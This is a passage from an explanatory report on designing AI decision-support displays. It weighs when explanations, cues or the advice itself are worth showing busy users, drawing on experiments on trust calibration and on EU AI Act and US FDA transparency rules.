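Removing information doesn't damage trust calibration if users can still tell which advice to doubt. An explanation that sounds equally convincing whether the advice is right or wrong doesn't help them do that, but a note that a patient's last blood test is missing might. If a designer removes both, users can still learn how often the system is right overall, but they lose a way of telling when it is likely to be wrong.

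Busy users, such as a doctor with a full waiting room, have the least time to read an explanation. They are also less likely to notice that a case is unusual, so they may have the greatest need for an on-screen warning.

### Changing the display to suit the user

One possible solution is to vary the amount of information from moment to moment. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) first measured the effects of three fixed displays. They analyzed data from 196 people who searched simulated buildings for gunmen with a robot's help. Before entering a building, people chose light armor, which made the search take 3 seconds, or heavy armor, which made it take 7. Anyone in light armor who met gunmen lost another 20 seconds. The robot recommended one type of armor and was right 70% of the time, though participants didn't know this figure.

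The sparsest display gave only the robot's report and recommendation. The middle display added a bar showing how much danger the robot had sensed. The fullest also included seven thermal images from inside the building, so people could look for gunmen themselves. People made the best decisions with the fullest display, but took the longest.

The images mattered because the recommendation was worth little by itself. When the robot recommended light armor, there was still a 30% chance of gunmen, so following the advice took an average of

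0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds

Heavy armor always took 7 seconds, so someone who saw only the recommendation would have done best to ignore it and always wear heavy armor. If they could also check the images, they could have saved time in the empty buildings.

Akash and colleagues then modeled how people's workload and trust changed from one building to the next. They treated slow responses as a sign of high workload and agreement with the robot as a sign of trust, so their measure of trust is a measure of reliance. When people's workload seemed low, more information usually made it more likely to rise. When their workload seemed high, the fullest display was the most likely to keep it high, and the middle display was more likely to lower it than the sparsest one. The researchers suggest that the sparsest display gave people too little information to decide.

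For a busy user, one extra cue may therefore be easier to handle than no cue or a full set of evidence. But this conclusion is based on response times, and people can also respond slowly because they are checking carefully.

In two further experiments, with 197 people after exclusions, a program used each person's recent responses to choose the display for the next building. The researchers tried three versions of the program, which weighted correct decisions and speed differently. The two that gave more weight to correct decisions showed the thermal images when a person seemed very likely to accept whatever the robot recommended.

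All three versions fell between the sparsest and fullest displays on both decision quality and speed. One produced better decisions than the middle display but took longer. Varying the display therefore offered a compromise without removing the tradeoff. The researchers didn't test a program that switched displays at random, which might have produced a similar compromise. They also built their model with data from people who saw the same display for a whole mission, so it doesn't account for any effort needed to adjust to a changing display.

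### A rule for when to explain

A designer can compare the benefits and costs of an explanation with a simple rule. An explanation is worth showing if

p·g > (1 − p)·w·h + c

Here p is the chance that the advice is right, g is the accuracy that the explanation adds when the advice is right, and h is the accuracy it takes away when the advice is wrong. w is how much worse it is to lose a point of accuracy when the advice is wrong than to fail to gain one when the advice is right. c is the burden of reading, measured in the same units as g and h.

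For the medical students studied by Khanna and colleagues (p = 0.73, g = 6.3 points and h = 4.9 points), an explanation that takes no time or effort to read is worth showing unless w exceeds about 3.5. This threshold is uncertain, mainly because the experiment included far fewer cases of wrong advice than of correct advice. The paper's 95% interval for h runs from 1.8 to 8.0 points, so the threshold could be anywhere from about 9.3 down to 2.1. The smaller gain reported in the paper's undated version gives a threshold of about 2.5.

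Reading time can lower the threshold considerably. Suppose a doctor spends 60 seconds on each case, and a case is 20 percentage points more likely to be decided correctly if she reviews it than if she leaves it to the AI. Spending six seconds on an explanation then uses a tenth of the time she needs to review another case, which is equivalent to losing 2 percentage points. When c is 2, explanations are worthwhile only if w is below about 2. A hurried doctor who skims the explanation may also gain less from it, which would lower the threshold further.

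A more accurate AI has the opposite effect. If p rose to 0.95 and nothing else changed, the threshold would be about 24. But g would probably shrink, because people who know an AI is nearly always right will accept most of its advice without an explanation. Some evidence suggests g can be small even with a less accurate AI. Teng and colleagues found no significant gain from correct explanations. If the true gain were zero, the rule would exclude any explanation that did harm when the advice was wrong.

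The rule also covers explanations that help people catch mistakes. For these, h is negative, because the explanation raises accuracy when the advice is wrong. Such an explanation is worth showing however serious the AI's mistakes are, if it doesn't take too long to read. A designer therefore needs to measure g and h for their own explanation and users, rather than borrow the figures from Khanna and colleagues' students.

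### Would it help to explain only some of the advice?

Khanna and colleagues used their results to simulate two selective policies. One showed explanations only when the AI's confidence was above a cut-off, and the other showed them only to students whose own diagnoses were less accurate than average. They report an average accuracy gain of 3.3 points from always explaining, 4.4 from explaining only confident advice, and 4.7 from explaining only to the less accurate students, and conclude that selective explanation is better.

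These figures aren't comparable. The 4.4 points apply only to the 52% of cases in which students would see an explanation, and the 4.7 points only to the half of students who would see one. Averaged over all decisions, both gains are about 2.3 points, which is less than the 3.3 from always explaining.

The paper's estimates of economic value have the same problem, as well as a numerical error. The paper values always explaining at $1.82 billion a year, assuming 500 million diagnoses and $11,000 per error, but those inputs give about $182 billion.

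Selective explanation can still be better when accepting wrong advice is especially harmful. The table shows the average result of applying the decision rule to the paper's estimates. The average covers all decisions, including those without an explanation, and ignores the time and effort of reading.

| Policy | Decisions with an explanation | Net gain if w = 1 | Net gain if w = 3 | Net gain if w = 5 |
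|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always explain | 100% | 3.3 | 0.6 | −2.0 |
| Explain only confident advice | 52% | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Explain only to less accurate students | 50% | 2.3 | 1.4 | 0.5 |

Both selective policies do better than constant explanation when w is above about 2. They also save reading time, and counting that would lower the threshold. But the differences between the policies are uncertain. For example, the estimated harm when confident advice is wrong is 2.5 points with a standard error of 1.9, so it could easily be as large as the 4.9 points for all wrong advice.

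A policy that depends on the AI's confidence works only if confidence indicates which advice is right. In this study it hardly did, since the AI was right in 74.4% of cases above the confidence cut-off and 73.4% of all cases, which implies about 72% below the cut-off. The paper also describes the cut-off inconsistently, sometimes as 85% confidence and sometimes as the 85th percentile. A cut-off at the 85th percentile would leave only 15% of cases above it, but 52% were above it.

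Sorting users by skill is difficult too. The researchers knew the right answer to every case, but a hospital often doesn't learn it until much later, if at all. Fifteen cases are also too few to measure skill well. A student who is right 60% of the time would often get as few as 7 or as many as 11 right. Khanna and colleagues acknowledge that tracking doctors' performance would require changes to privacy rules.

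It is also unclear which users should go without explanations. In the most accurate quarter of students, explanations added 4.2 points when the AI was right and subtracted 10.0 when it was wrong. The paper reports this as a net loss of 2.0 points, but its own formula gives a gain of about 0.4. Explanations would do these students more harm than good if w were above about 1.1, so it could be sensible to withhold them. But in Xu and colleagues' study of skin disease, explaining only to less skilled users would have been the wrong policy, because explanations helped experienced doctors even when the AI was wrong and misled members of the public.

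The simulation also assumes that people don't react when an explanation is missing, but some people in Kim and colleagues' chatbot experiment took that as a reason to go against the model. If a hospital showed explanations only for confident advice, doctors might similarly come to treat a missing explanation as a warning. With Khanna and colleagues' cut-off, unexplained advice would still be right about 72% of the time, so doctors who rejected it would mostly be rejecting correct advice.

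The policy based on skill is less likely to cause this problem, since each user would see explanations either always or never. Neither policy has been tested directly; the researchers calculated the effects from students who saw explanations on every case or on none.

### Showing advice only when it is likely to help

A designer can also withhold the advice itself. Noti and Chen (2022) tested this in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* with 1,096 people recruited online. Each person read descriptions of 50 defendants and estimated how likely each defendant was to commit a crime or fail to appear in court if released before trial. In most groups, people could revise some or all of their estimates after seeing an algorithm's.

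For one group, a second program decided when to show the algorithm's estimate. Noti and Chen had trained this program on 6,250 estimates from an earlier experiment to predict when the algorithm would be closer to the truth than the person. Another group saw the algorithm's estimate at random times. A further group saw it only when it actually was closer to the truth. Such perfect timing is impossible in practice, but it shows the most that better timing could achieve.

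The score in the table is 1 minus the squared error, so a perfect score is 1. An estimate above 30% counts as high risk in the last two columns.

| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Share of cases | Average score | Rated high risk but kept the terms | Rated low risk but broke the terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0.719 | 52.6% | 36.3% |
| Always | 100% | 0.770 | 38.0% | 41.8% |
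| At random | About a third | 0.755 | 39.4% | 43.6% |
| When the program predicted it would help | 37% | 0.781 | 22.9% | 51.4% |
| Only when it was closer to the truth | 39% | 0.825 | 19.6% | 37.5% |

People scored higher if the program chose when to show the algorithm's estimate than if they always saw it. Showing the estimate at random did not help, so the benefit came from choosing the right cases and not just from showing less.

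The improvement was modest, however. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80. About a third of the defendants broke their terms, so someone who answered 30% every time would have scored about 0.78, roughly the same as the group with the algorithm. That group also rated fewer people as high risk overall. It wrongly gave that rating to far fewer defendants who kept their terms, but missed more who broke them. Whether this is an improvement depends on how a court weighs unnecessary detention against a missed crime.

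People didn't become much more selective about the advice they saw. When their first estimate differed from the algorithm's, they switched to the algorithm's exact estimate 74% of the time if the program chose when to show it and 68% of the time if it was shown at random. People who always saw the algorithm's estimate adopted it only 31% of the time, which fits the scarcity effect. The better results therefore came mainly from the program's choice of cases. If the program chose badly, people would probably follow the advice almost as readily.

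Less frequent advice did seem to preserve people's independent judgment. People without advice gave a first estimate of zero risk in 10.5% of cases, and those who saw advice less often through the program did so in 11.0%. People who always saw the algorithm's estimates, which were never zero, almost stopped giving estimates of zero themselves. This was a loss because those estimates were more accurate than average.

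The design has two limitations for busy users. People had to give their own estimate before the program could decide whether to show the algorithm's, which takes time. And when the program showed nothing, their first estimate was final, so they had no chance to become more confident in it, as a doctor might when the program doesn't show a different answer.

In the computer simulations in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022), advising people on every case worked best when they always recognized advice that would improve their decisions and considering it took no effort. Methods that tried to learn when to withhold advice did worse there because they sometimes withheld useful advice. When the simulated people judged advice imperfectly, a method that accounted for which advice they were likely to accept did better. Real people also judge advice imperfectly, but the experiments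 on advice show that they differ widely in how they judge it.

### What can designers safely leave out?

A cue helps with trust calibration case by case if it appears at different rates with right and wrong advice. Suppose an AI is wrong in 270 of 1,000 cases, and a note about missing data appears in 40% of the wrong cases and 5% of the right ones. The note then appears in 108 wrong cases and about 37 right ones, so a doctor who sees it should expect the advice to be wrong about 75% of the time. When the note doesn't appear, the chance of error is about 19%. If the designer removes the note from the system, the doctor's best estimate is a 27% chance of error in every case.

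If a generic reason appears in every case, the chance of error is 27% with or without it, so removing it doesn't harm the doctor's calibration. The apartment-pricing formula in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments was similarly generic, but the red message about bathrooms was a cue worth keeping.

Facts that rarely change, such as the system's overall accuracy, can go in training or a manual, but users need to hear about them again if an update changes the system's performance. Repeated warnings are also good candidates for removal, although the hospital evidence shows that filters can remove important alerts along with the repeats.

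An accurate explanation can be a poor cue to whether the AI's advice is correct. In a study of chest X-rays, Kayser and colleagues found that accurate explanations of wrong advice misled people, and inaccurate explanations of correct advice also made them perform worse. An accurate description of a shadow on the lung is therefore a useful sign that the diagnosis is right only if the AI tends to describe X-rays less accurately when its diagnosis is wrong.

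The same type of cue can be essential in one system and useless in another. The vehicle program's confidence labels separated advice that was right 90% of the time from advice that was right 60% of the time, whereas the AI's confidence in Khanna and colleagues' study barely separated right advice from wrong. Before testing a display on people, designers can take past cases with known answers and count how often each cue appeared when the advice was right and when it was wrong. A cue that passes this test still has to be noticeable and easy to understand.

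Progressive disclosure shows users a short version first and lets them open the rest, so no information is removed. In 2019, Aaron Springer and Steve Whittaker suggested that simple feedback may benefit people at first by helping them form a working idea of how a system operates. But they noted that it can hide the system's errors, which is a serious drawback when the user's job is to catch them.

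The experiments on sources show that much depends on how easy it is to open the second layer. Most people in Kim and colleagues' experiment never clicked on a link, while nearly everyone in Warren and colleagues' fact-checking study opened at least one of the documents beside the verdict. The tasks differed in other ways too, but a designer shouldn't assume that busy users will click. People who already doubt the advice are probably also the most likely to look further, so a warning in the second layer could miss the people who need it most. It is safer to put any cue that helps users tell correct advice from incorrect advice beside the advice itself, and the longer reasons behind a click.

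### What the law requires

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants, to be transparent enough that the organizations using them can interpret their output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and limitations, including foreseeable circumstances that could create risks.

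Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can, as far as is appropriate, understand each system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

Neither article requires explanations for all of a high-risk system's advice, although Khanna and colleagues describe the Act as doing so. A provider could put fixed information in the instructions and keep the decision screen short. But removing the only sign that a particular recommendation is unreliable could make it harder to meet Article 14, since overseers would have less to help them decide when to override the system.

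The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act but left the wording of Articles 13 and 14 unchanged. However, it allows the European Commission to limit how these and other requirements apply to AI in certain regulated products, if the laws on those products protect people at least as well. The Commission has until August 2, 2027 to specify which products and requirements this covers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the amendments entered into force on July 27, 2026.

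The amendments also delayed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. By October 2026, standards bodies had published only one of the technical standards that would help providers show compliance. It covers quality management, so providers still have no official standard for how much to show users.

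Under the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises health professionals doesn't count as a medical device, so it is exempt from the Food and Drug Administration's device rules. To qualify, the software must, among other things, let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations so that they don't have to rely primarily on those recommendations. This gives developers a legal incentive to provide reasons, but the law doesn't require every medical AI system to explain its recommendations.

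In its 2022 guidance, the FDA recommended describing the software's logic, data and testing in plain language, and pointing out missing or unexpected data for the individual patient. It generally excluded software for time-critical decisions from the exemption, because professionals may not have time to review the basis for the advice. In January 2026, the FDA replaced this guidance with a version more lenient towards some software that offers a single recommendation. The 2016 Act still sets the legal test of independent review, so a developer that saves doctors time by removing the reasons for the software's advice could lose the exemption.
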